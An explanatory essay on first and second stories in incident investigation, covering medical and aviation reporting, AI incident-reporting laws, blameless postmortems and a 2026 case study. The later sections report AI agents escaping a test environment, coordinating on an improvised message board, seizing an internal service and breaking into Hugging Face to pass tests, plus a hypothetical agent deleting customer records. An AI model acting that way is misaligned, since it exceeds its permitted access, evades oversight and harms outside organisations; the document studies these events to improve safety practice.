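# First and second stories in AI incident reporting and databases

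## What first and second stories are

An incident report is an account of something that went wrong, or nearly did, written so that other people can learn from it. Airlines and hospitals have collected such reports for decades. Companies, researchers and lawmakers are now building systems to collect them for AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system contributed to harm. Accident researchers distinguish two kinds of account, and how much people learn depends on which kind a system collects. A first story is a quick account that only names an error or a culprit. A second story explains why people's actions made sense to them at the time and which conditions combined to produce the harm.

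Cook, Woods and Miller (1998) set out the distinction in *A Tale of Two Stories*, their report on a workshop for about twenty safety researchers and as many leaders from American health care. The participants compared famous medical accidents with less famous problems that researchers had studied closely. In one of the famous cases, a surgeon in Florida amputated the wrong leg of a patient named Willie King. Public attention went to the surgeon, and the regulators revoked his licence to "send a message". But because the human body is symmetrical, operating on the wrong side is a standing risk, and hospitals guard against it. Cook and colleagues wanted to know why all of those guards had failed together, which revoking a licence does not explain.

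### Three contrasts

Woods, Dekker and colleagues (2010) summarize the difference between first and second stories in a three-row table in *Behind Human Error*, a textbook on how people and complex systems fail.

The top row concerns cause and effect. In a first story, human error is the cause of the failure, whereas in a second story it is an effect of weaknesses deeper in the organisation, so the inquiry starts with finding an error. Woods and colleagues give an example from 1943, when the American military psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated why pilots of three types of aircraft kept retracting the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. The two controls were side by side and nearly identical. On a fourth type, the C-47, they were apart and worked differently, and its copilots never made the mistake. The label "pilot error" was accurate for all of these mishaps but did not help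 prevent more. It remains popular, and surveys of incidents in anaesthesia have attributed 70 to 75 percent of them to the human element. Woods and colleagues argue that such a figure counts judgments made afterwards, and that "human error" is not a category of behaviour that anyone can tabulate.

The middle row is about the phrase "they should have", which passes for an explanation in a first story. Sidney Dekker, who co-wrote the book, argues in *They Should Have …*, a chapter of his own field guide, that such phrases describe events that did not happen. They don't explain why the people involved did what they did.

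The last row deals with remedies. In the first story, carelessness caused the accident, so telling people to be more careful should prevent another. The second story leads people to keep looking for the system's weak points, because even a well-motivated person will meet the same conditions when they next use the same controls.

### One drug error, told twice

Cook and colleagues describe four near misses with one model of infusion device, a computerised machine that controls how fast a drug flows into a patient. In the earliest, an anaesthesia team assembled the device wrongly before heart surgery. During the operation a drug that lowers blood pressure ran freely into the patient, and nobody noticed until the bag was empty. The team counteracted it with other drugs, and the patient suffered no lasting harm. In the first story of this incident, the cause was operator error. The manufacturer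 and the senior practitioners saw it that way, and others in the department assumed that their own skill and vigilance would have prevented it.

The second story begins with a patient whose blood pressure was rising. An anaesthetist switched on the infusion device, which was already set up with a drug to lower it. An alarm sounded and the screen showed no flow. An anaesthesiologist checked the tubing, found the valves between the device and the patient closed, and opened them. By then the pressure had fallen, so nobody restarted the infusion, which the team believed had never begun. But only the closed valves had been holding the drug back, and once they were open it flowed into the patient.

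As the pressure fell further, the team injected other drugs and checked the row of devices for an explanation. This device's display showed that it was not running. They pressed its off button anyway, which cut the power but did not block the tube. The device's sensor hid the chamber where they might have seen drops falling, and foil covered the bag to protect the drug from light. They found the bag empty only when they began to prepare another infusion.

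A week later a senior practitioner had a near miss with the same kind of device, which went on delivering a drug while its screen was blank, something everyone had thought impossible. The researchers took the device away and varied the setup of a second one until it did the same, with a video camera running and the manufacturer's representative present. They also watched ordinary operations and saw that staff misassembled the device on other days too, without consequences, because the other conditions were missing. People had been working around the design for some time. One practitioner started the morning by running all the devices at a high rate into a garbage pail to test them before the patient arrived.

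Little of this reached the US government's reporting system for medical devices. In its entry, the manufacturer mentioned a "custom" setup, said the device had worked as designed and implied that the user had behaved erratically. Other entries were like "user reports problem; cannot duplicate problem". None had enough narrative for a researcher to compare one event with another.

### Why first stories come so easily

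The anaesthesia team worked at the sharp end of the system, where people deal directly with the hazardous process. Managers, regulators, designers and suppliers are at the blunt end and set the resources and constraints for those at the sharp end. They often ask for more output and fewer failures at once, and people at the sharp end have to reconcile the two. But after an accident, the search for causes tends to stop at the person closest to it who could have acted differently. *Perspectives on Human Error* traces this pattern through aviation, industry, transport and medicine.

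Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been foreseeable once it is known, is a large part of the reason. Anyone who already knows about the empty bag will read the falling blood pressure as an obvious clue. A typical experiment measures a closely related effect, outcome bias, which concerns the quality of a decision rather than its foreseeability. Researchers give two groups the same story with different endings and ask them to rate the characters' conduct. Readers find the conduct flawed when the ending is bad and acceptable when it is good. Both biases make an investigator more likely to find fault after an accident, and warning people about the effect does not remove it.

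Investigators guard against this bias with a working assumption called local rationality, which is that people act sensibly given what they knew, wanted and attended to at the time. Woods and colleagues derive it from Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human reasoning. The assumption does not imply that the decision was good, and it does not cover deliberate harm. Engineers at the online marketplace Etsy adopted it for their blameless postmortems, reviews in which people can describe their mistakes without fear of punishment. Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy* explains that the engineer would not have taken the action if it had not made sense to them.

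### Why one root cause is not enough

In the cases they studied, Cook and colleagues found that accidents happened only when several factors combined. The factors were "each necessary but only jointly sufficient" for the accident, so it would not have happened if any one had been missing. Many organisations, by contrast, end an investigation by naming a root cause.

In the operating room, these factors included the faulty assembly, the opened valves, a display that reported no flow, a bag and drip chamber that nobody could see into, and an off button that did not stop the drug. If the assembly had been correct, no drug would have escaped, and if the display had been accurate, the team would probably have caught the leak within minutes. Because "without this it would not have happened" is true of several factors, that test cannot single out one of them as the cause. People who name one choose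 it for other reasons, such as how close it was to the harm or who would have to pay for the repair. Fixing only that factor leaves the others in place to contribute to another accident.

It is hard to prove that an accident would not have happened without a particular condition. The researchers were able to rebuild one of the failures on a bench, but few investigators can do that, and conditions like fatigue or short staffing often only make an accident more likely. The case against a single root cause still holds if several conditions contributed and none was enough on its own.

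### Five questions for any account

These ideas yield a test for any incident account, whatever the industry.

1. What did the people involved know and want?
2. What pressures and resources shaped their choices?
3. Which earlier warnings were there, and how did people read them at the time?
4. What normally kept things safe?
5. How did the factors combine?

The manufacturer's entry on the infusion device contains no answer to any of them. Cook and colleagues answer the first and the last well. They answer the third by describing co-workers who already thought the device quirky and accepted that as normal, and the fourth with the garbage pail. Their answer to the second is the least complete. They explain the demands of heart surgery but say little about how the hospital came to choose this device or why the manufacturer designed it as it did, so even a good second story can cover the sharp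 end better than the blunt end.

### When the culprit is a model

"The model misbehaved" can end an inquiry just as "human error" can. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, deletes a company's customer records while tidying a server. "The model misbehaved" is accurate, but it leaves out who gave the agent permission to delete, whether it had removed smaller things before, and why there was no backup.

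*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies systems safety, the engineering discipline that studies accidents as products of whole systems, to AI. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for a model's performance.) The paper defines an AI system as the model together with its data, interface, staff, review process and the company's incentives. Safety is a property of this whole system, and accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. The paper argues that good benchmark results are necessary but do not establish that a product is safe in use. One of its examples is a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients and used past health care costs as a measure of illness. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about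 bias but did not see that the measure they chose was biased.

Blame in an AI case may also fall on a person. In 2018 an Uber car under automated control failed to recognise a person with a bicycle and killed them, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues call the driver a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a human who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. People who only watch automation grow complacent and lose track of the situation, which makes them a poor backup.

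Kroll and colleagues also insist that AI is not exceptional, but their argument needs an addition. The infusion researchers could ask the anaesthetists what they had believed and test the device on a bench. A model's behaviour, however, comes from training, and its developers did not write it line by line. An investigator who looks only at the organisation around the model will not learn why this agent deleted the records when another might have asked first. So the first of the five questions needs a counterpart for the model: what instructions and information were in its input, and what had its training rewarded? The answer explains the model's behaviour, but the other four questions are still needed to explain how that behaviour led to harm.

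### Where an inquiry may stop

A second story has no natural end, because an investigator can ask why again at each level of explanation. The first edition of *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) opens with a parable on this point. An operator enters the wrong number and a machine blows up. Some "enlightened people" explain that the fault lies with the managers and designers. The managers reply that they entered no numbers, and the designers that they followed the rules of their profession. They had deadlines and budgets, and nobody had told them what would happen. Then someone asks how anyone can know the proposed fixes are worth the money, and the enlightened people hesitate. Human Reliability's *The Second Story Has Layers* (2026), a post by a safety consultancy, describes similar layers from the practitioner's side. Decisions made years before underlie the conditions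 on the day, and the organisation's whole approach to managing risk underlies those decisions.

Time and money are only part of the difficulty. Managers, like operators, act in ways that make sense given their knowledge and goals at the time, and hindsight distorts how their decisions look later. An inquiry that ends by blaming the executive who cut the training budget still produces a first story, about a manager instead of an operator.

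In the preface to the same edition, Woods and colleagues write that research that starts from the label "human error" must aim at changes that make systems safer. An inquiry with that aim can stop once it has found something that somebody can change. Chapanis did not need to explain why the aircraft makers had put the two controls together. The infusion researchers designed a new interface, with a visible control that stopped the flow and a display of what the device was doing, and use of the old device declined.

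The rule needs a condition, because "retrain the operator" is also a change. Woods and colleagues note that other practitioners, whatever their skill or motivation, remain exposed to the same factors, so the change has to protect the next competent person who meets the same situation. What can be changed also depends on who is investigating. A hospital can stop buying a device but cannot redesign its off button. An inquiry that stops at what its own organisation can change should therefore still record what it found beyond that point, for a reader who can act on it.

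## Getting reports in: protection for reporters and duties to report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of the TWA crash, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, and began work in April 1976. People who propose reporting systems for AI often model them on ASRS.

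### How the ASRS works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their certificates. It pays for the ASRS, but NASA runs it, because pilots are more likely to confide in an agency that cannot punish them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. A report passes through five steps.

1. Somebody writes an account of a hazard or an incident. Anyone may do so, and NASA has separate forms for pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators.
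2. NASA screens the report. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Department of Justice and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. In both cases the names stay on it.
3. An analyst reads the account and can contact the reporter with questions. The reporter's details are on a detachable strip, which NASA stamps with the date and returns as a receipt. NASA keeps no copy of the strip.
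4. Staff delete anything else that could identify the reporter or the other people in the account.
5. NASA sends alerts to organisations that can fix the hazard, and uses the reports in research, a monthly newsletter and a public database.

The third step contributes most to the second story because the analysts can ask a pilot what the clearance seemed to mean at the time. They can do this only before NASA returns the strip. The analysts are retired controllers and mechanics and active or retired pilots, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

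The FAA gives reporters two kinds of protection. A federal regulation forbids it to use an ASRS report, or anything derived from one, to punish a violation, unless the information concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA may learn of the same violation from another source. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

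- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is the proof. A just culture needs a line between honest mistakes and punishable conduct, and these exceptions are one way to draw it.

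NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and now usually gets over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 260 from mechanics. It issued 36 alerts that month and has issued more than 8,150 since the system began. NASA credits the reports with contributing to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight.

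In October 2026 the FAA extended protection to the safety reports and risk assessments that airlines and other organisations share through a partnership called the US Aviation Safety Team, as Ryan reports in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (2026). Under the order, the FAA will generally not release this material in response to freedom-of-information requests. The order does not cover reckless conduct, deliberate falsification, substance abuse or possible crimes, and the FAA may still publish findings with the identities removed. The order does not change the ASRS.

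### What voluntary reports cannot show

Reporting to NASA is voluntary. The waiver gives pilots a reason to file if they suspect they broke a rule, but those who noticed nothing have no reason to. If reports about one runway double, the runway may have become more dangerous, or it may have more traffic or have been mentioned in the newsletter. Nobody knows how many similar events went unreported, so the reports cannot be used to calculate a rate. The public database is also selective, because NASA chooses the most pertinent reports for it. Researchers can use these accounts to learn how a misunderstanding comes about, but not how common it is.

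Other records can sometimes fill the gap. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. The study used several sources of reports to estimate that 91 percent of the collisions were recorded in the FAA's systems.

The ASRS has also proved hard to copy. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, which it says followed the aviation model. Wei and Heim, who compared incident reporting in nine industries, found that only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. They doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join such a system. AI companies compete closely and guard details of their models. Their staff also have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

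### Why AI companies share little

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection that its editors build from press reports. He had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but after eight years few have. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames liability law. A claimant has to prove harm to win damages, and an incident record documents harm. In an American lawsuit, the claimant can demand a company's internal documents through a process called discovery, so a candid record of causes is most useful to the person suing. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction while about 2,000 similar suits awaited the result.

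McGregor argues from incentives and does not measure how many records companies have left unwritten. Aviation still gets reports even though airlines are also sued, but an ASRS report would be of little use to a claimant because it comes from an individual, carries no names after processing and normally does not concern an accident. A company's file on an injury caused by its own product would be more useful in a lawsuit.

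Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how much they use it, and none of these three categories is for accounts of accidents.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. In the case of the agent that deletes a company's customer records, the lawyers might pass on a requirement that agents ask before deleting anything. Engineers could follow it without learning about any earlier deletions, or about a deadline that had led a manager to approve broad permissions. An engineer who later found the confirmation step tiresome would then have no way to judge whether it was safe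 to remove.

The lawyers' selection is unlikely to be neutral either. Earlier warnings and commercial pressure can help a claimant show negligence, so they are the facts a lawyer has most reason to withhold. An account also needs these facts to get beyond the sharp end. McGregor's method is still better than keeping no record, and a company could keep the full account in a privileged legal file, but other companies and most of the company's own staff would learn nothing from that file.

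He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they have decades of practice sharing information about software vulnerabilities and companies object less. He may be too hopeful about the politics. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Operators will have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). But the rule implementing the law was still waiting for White House review in November 2026, Mascellino reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

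Starting with security also affects which incidents get reported and how they are explained. A typical security incident has an attacker who is easy to blame, while an AI agent that deletes records on its own initiative may not fit the reporting form. McGregor wants governments to label such collections explicitly as security data and broaden them later. If governments never broaden them, the collections will leave out the accidents that most need a second story.

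### What companies have to report

A duty to report only works if someone notices the incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. Researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that the companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests. An AI test may therefore have no human witness, unlike a flight, where the ASRS can count on a pilot who was in the cockpit.

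Once somebody notices an incident, the main duties to report it come from European law and American state law. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will have little effect until those rules are in force, so providers will need to check the current text for the date.

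Since August 2025, a separate, binding duty in Article 55 has applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how they can meet it.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table shows the state laws as enacted in 2025. Its last row covers *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary federal guidance from the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA).

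| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses | Explanation of causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No | The provider must investigate and take corrective action |
| EU Code of Practice | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report, with later updates | Only as background to a serious incident | Yes: the chain of events and a root cause analysis |
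| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Only the deception trigger | No: a short, plain description |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | 72 hours | Much as in California | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Significant uninstructed action by an agent that breaks its operator's limits | None that binds | Yes | Companies should collect and analyse evidence |

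When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's high threshold for reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

The Code of Practice comes closest to calling for a second story. Its root cause analysis covers the inputs to the model and the safeguards that failed, so a good report would explain what the model did and why nothing stopped it. The analysis does not specifically cover why people at the company had accepted a weak safeguard. GovAI adds that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. A thorough account can therefore go no further than the regulator in Brussels.

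The federal guidance has the widest definition. It covers agents in development, evaluation and use, even if they affect nobody outside the company, and it defines a near miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. It excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by planting malicious text in an agent's input. Its last three practices are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly, all of which are voluntary.

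Congress is also considering H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. Its sponsors introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0. In mid-September, however, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The rival FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would set one national standard for incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

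Mandatory reports are useful even when they explain little. Wei and Heim cite a study of American state laws that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 percent on average, perhaps because companies took more care. The wording of such laws matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies kept quiet even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13 percent in states that closed this loophole.

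### Proposals for a better system

Reformers disagree mostly about who should report and what the reports are for. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) propose three channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents. Individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs could submit what they had seen. Each channel makes up for a weakness in another. Voluntary reporting in American health care, for instance, left out many incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They would also set common minimum requirements for all the channels and have an independent agency investigate significant incidents.

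Wei and Heim do not recommend a single design. They list seven choices that a designer has to make:

- the goal of the system
- who sends and who receives reports
- whether it covers safety, security or rights
- how close to harm an event must come
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what happens after a report arrives

The choice of goal limits the other choices. Few systems both help people learn from incidents and hold companies responsible for them, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer the facts. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes. On this view, reports from CSET's mandatory and voluntary channels should probably not go to the same office. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) had proposed a national hub for voluntary AI reports, most likely at NIST, which has no power to fine anyone.

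A learning system has most to gain from near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. People can also discuss a near miss more frankly, since nobody is injured or suing. But if every odd action by an agent counts, the receiving agency will get more reports than it can handle, so the reporting threshold needs to be set as carefully as in a mandatory system.

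GovAI's brief starts from the incidents of 2026 and makes seven recommendations. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would get an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data and plan fixes, and someone would check that they made the fixes and that the lessons reached the rest of the industry. The brief also calls for more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, and for governments to try out a safe harbour, a legal promise to limit how a report can be used against whoever made it.

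Requiring companies to report near misses is the biggest departure from existing practice among these, since Wei and Heim found that most near-miss systems are voluntary. The argument for requiring it is that AI companies have shown little willingness to report voluntarily. But the rules on preserving data may do more for the second story, because an investigator can still interview an engineer months later but can't reconstruct an agent's input if the company has deleted the logs.

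### A safe harbour for whom?

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. If McGregor is right about lawsuits, companies won't report candidly without some protection of this kind. They will write short reports that satisfy the law but don't explain what happened.

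The objection is that a safe harbour can shield a company from the people it has hurt. People injured by an AI system usually cannot see how it worked, so the company's own account may be the best evidence of what went wrong. If the law keeps that account out of court, the injured people lose that evidence so that others can learn from the incident.

The ASRS offers less support for a broad safe harbour than its reputation suggests. Its protections do not cover accidents. The waiver lifts a penalty that the FAA would otherwise impose, but its terms do not stop an injured passenger from suing. A safe harbour that covered harm already done would go well beyond the aviation model.

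This objection has little force for near misses, because there is usually no victim who would be deprived of evidence, so it makes sense to pilot the protection there. When someone has been harmed, a narrower protection could keep the report itself out of court but still let the claimant use the logs, messages and witnesses. Companies would gain less from this, and it is uncertain whether they would report more frankly in return. IAPS would also support penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Any such protection needs these penalties, because a company should not be protected for submitting a misleading report.

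The ASRS protects individuals, whereas the AI proposals mostly protect companies. A pilot can report a confusing procedure without asking the airline. Under a company safe harbour, an engineer who knows that the team skipped a permissions review to meet a launch date still depends on the employer to include that in its report. A regulator also could not simply offer the engineer a waived suspension, as it does for pilots, because AI engineers have no federal licence to suspend. They fear dismissal instead.

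A neutral body could take reports directly from people at AI companies, as NASA does from pilots. Removing names protects pilots because there are many thousands of them. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a detailed account of an incident might identify the team that ran the test. The body would have to either remove some of the details that make a second story useful or win legal protection from dismissal for reporters it could not keep anonymous.

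## Investigating an incident without stopping at blame

After a report arrives, someone has to find out how the incident happened, usually by questioning people who may fear for their jobs. Many software companies do this through blameless postmortems. John Allspaw, who then ran technical operations at Etsy, popularised the practice in a 2012 post on the company's engineering blog. Google described its own version in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book about how its engineers keep large services running.

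### How a blameless postmortem works

In Etsy's *Blameless problem solving*, staff hold a postmortem after a significant incident whose outcome they did not expect. Google sets its triggers in advance, including an outage that users notice, any loss of data, intervention by an on-call engineer, a slow recovery, and a monitoring failure that left a person to discover the problem. Any team with a stake in the event can also ask for a postmortem. A company could sensibly use both approaches, because fixed triggers are harder for a busy or embarrassed team to argue away, while a surprise criterion covers odd events that did no damage.

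The people involved first put together a timeline. Each engineer describes what they did, what effects they saw, what they expected and assumed, and what they think happened, as Quartz reports in *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*. Logs usually record the actions, but only the engineers can supply their expectations and assumptions, and their memories start to shift once they know the outcome. Google's engineers keep a shared running document during an incident, which preserves some of what they believed at the time.

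In a later essay, *The Infinite Hows* (2014), Allspaw recommends asking "how" instead of "why", because "why" leads too easily to "who". "Why did you restart the server?" sounds like an accusation, so the engineer will defend the decision. "How could you tell that it was safe to restart?" prompts the engineer to name the alert, dashboard or instruction they relied on, which someone can then fix.

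At Google, the team that handled the incident drafts the document and senior engineers review it. They check whether the team kept the important data, assessed the full impact, investigated the causes deeply enough and chose suitable fixes. The template has a field for root causes, so reviewers need to notice when a team has stopped at the first one. Another field, for where the team got lucky, reveals conditions that could do more harm next time. Every follow-up action gets an owner and an entry in the bug tracker. The team then shares the document widely.

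Allspaw argues that punishment makes the next accident more likely. Engineers who have seen a colleague disciplined leave out details, so their managers know less about how people actually do the work, and the conditions behind the accident stay in place. He argues from experience and does not measure the effect. Etsy's staff emailed colleagues, sometimes the whole company, about their own mistakes so that others could avoid them, which suggests that they believed the promise not to punish them.

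### Who draws the line

Any just culture still punishes some conduct, such as sabotage, and organisations often try to define that conduct in advance with words like "negligent" and "reckless". Sidney Dekker, whose work Allspaw draws on, argues in *Just Culture* that definitions cannot settle which acts deserve punishment. Somebody still has to decide whether an act was negligent, and they do so already knowing how it ended. Dekker therefore thinks that who makes this decision matters more than how the conduct is defined. A prosecutor, a manager and a panel of fellow professionals may judge the same act differently, and people will only speak openly if they trust whoever decides.

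Where the line is drawn also matters. If a company could punish any breach of procedure, its engineers would keep quiet no matter who judged them. But Dekker's point exposes a conflict of interest that AI companies should worry about. If a team skips a permissions review to meet a launch date, the manager who set the date has a reason to call that decision reckless. A panel of engineers from other teams, with at least one member from outside the company, would be a fairer judge.

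### The accountability objection

One objection to blameless postmortems is that they can protect managers and companies from outside accountability, as well as protecting engineers from their managers. If a postmortem concludes that "the system failed", nobody who controlled the system has to answer for the failure. An executive who approved a weak safeguard may benefit more from a rule against blame than the engineer on duty.

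Dekker replies that punishment is only one form of accountability. In a retributive inquiry, investigators ask which rule somebody broke and what penalty they deserve, while in a restorative one they ask who was harmed, what those people need and who is obliged to provide it. On the restorative view, people are accountable when they give an honest account of what they did and help repair the damage. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* places blameless postmortems within this kind of "forward-looking accountability".

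The reply works only if powerful people give accounts as well. An engineer who explains a bad decision to colleagues has answered for it in Dekker's sense, but an executive who never takes part has not. Blamelessness is also an agreement between a company and its staff, so it does not bind victims outside the company. The company can decline to punish its engineers and still owe those victims damages.

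### What OpenAI's staff knew before the break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how an AI company investigates itself when outsiders have suffered the harm. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of a way to pass the test. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. It contains this sequence of events on the human side:

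- In late May, a team inside the company saw an agent using an improvised message board, although OpenAI had set the agents up to work separately. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the hacking evaluation, and they found that its agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
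- On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down a shared internal service. Responders discovered that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and closed the weakness they had found. The leaders in charge of detection and response were not aware of the message board or of what the agents' communication meant.
- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. Agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
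- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data.
- On 19 July, another alert started an investigation at OpenAI, which connected its agents to the break-in a day later.

OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal coding by agents, but not these evaluations. In a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident, so the monitors it had in July might have done worse.

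According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". That is accurate but, like saying what the staff should have done, it does not explain why carrying on seemed reasonable to them.

### Two reports and the five questions

METR released the results of an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the day OpenAI published its report. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, conducted the investigation. The table shows how far each report answers the five questions for any incident account.

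| Question | Company's report | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|
| What did the people involved know and want? | Detailed on the agents; on staff, little beyond who was unaware of the message board | Agents only |
| What pressures and resources shaped their choices? | Partly: testers needed some network access, and switched off safeguards to measure full ability | Only whether the test encouraged the agents' behaviour |
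| Which earlier warnings were there, and how did people read them? | The warnings, but hardly anything on how staff read them | Not in its terms |
| What normally kept things safe? | Yes, including the monitors that were not running | Not in its terms |
| How did the factors combine? | Yes for the technical failures, no for the decisions | Only for the agents' actions |

OpenAI explains its agents' behavior well. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it looked impossible. Training had also rewarded a related kind of cheating, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the incident.

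The staff get no comparable treatment. The biggest gap concerns 27 June, when the responders had found the message board and still advised against stopping. The evaluation asked agents to hack, so an alert about hacking may have looked like a sign that the test was working. OpenAI neither confirms this nor offers another explanation. It writes in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the companion post that they "should have". The post's 16-entry timeline, which is mostly about the agents, omits both the sighting in late May and the advice of 27 June.

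Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning and almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words. The companion post quotes the agents at length. One of them called its attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and then immediately thought of its goal. The quotes let readers follow that agent's hesitation, but the thinking of the people who let the test run is still missing.

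Mowshowitz fills part of the gap himself. He writes that the team decided in late May not to interfere and not to tell anyone higher up. OpenAI confirms only that the team saw the activity. The team may have made that decision, but it may also have told someone who did nothing, or taken the behaviour for another shortcut that models often try in training. When a company leaves out its employees' reasons, outsiders fill them in using knowledge of the outcome that the employees didn't have at the time.

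OpenAI's report is blameless in that it names no culprit among the staff. But postmortems avoid blame so that people will explain their actions, and the report lacks those explanations. OpenAI could have published them by job role, without names. It left the matter to a separate review of its processes, which was still under way in August. Lawyers may also have influenced the report, since outside counsel took part in the response and the security firm CrowdStrike assisted counsel. If McGregor's argument about liability is right, we would expect some silence, although OpenAI did disclose the earlier warnings.

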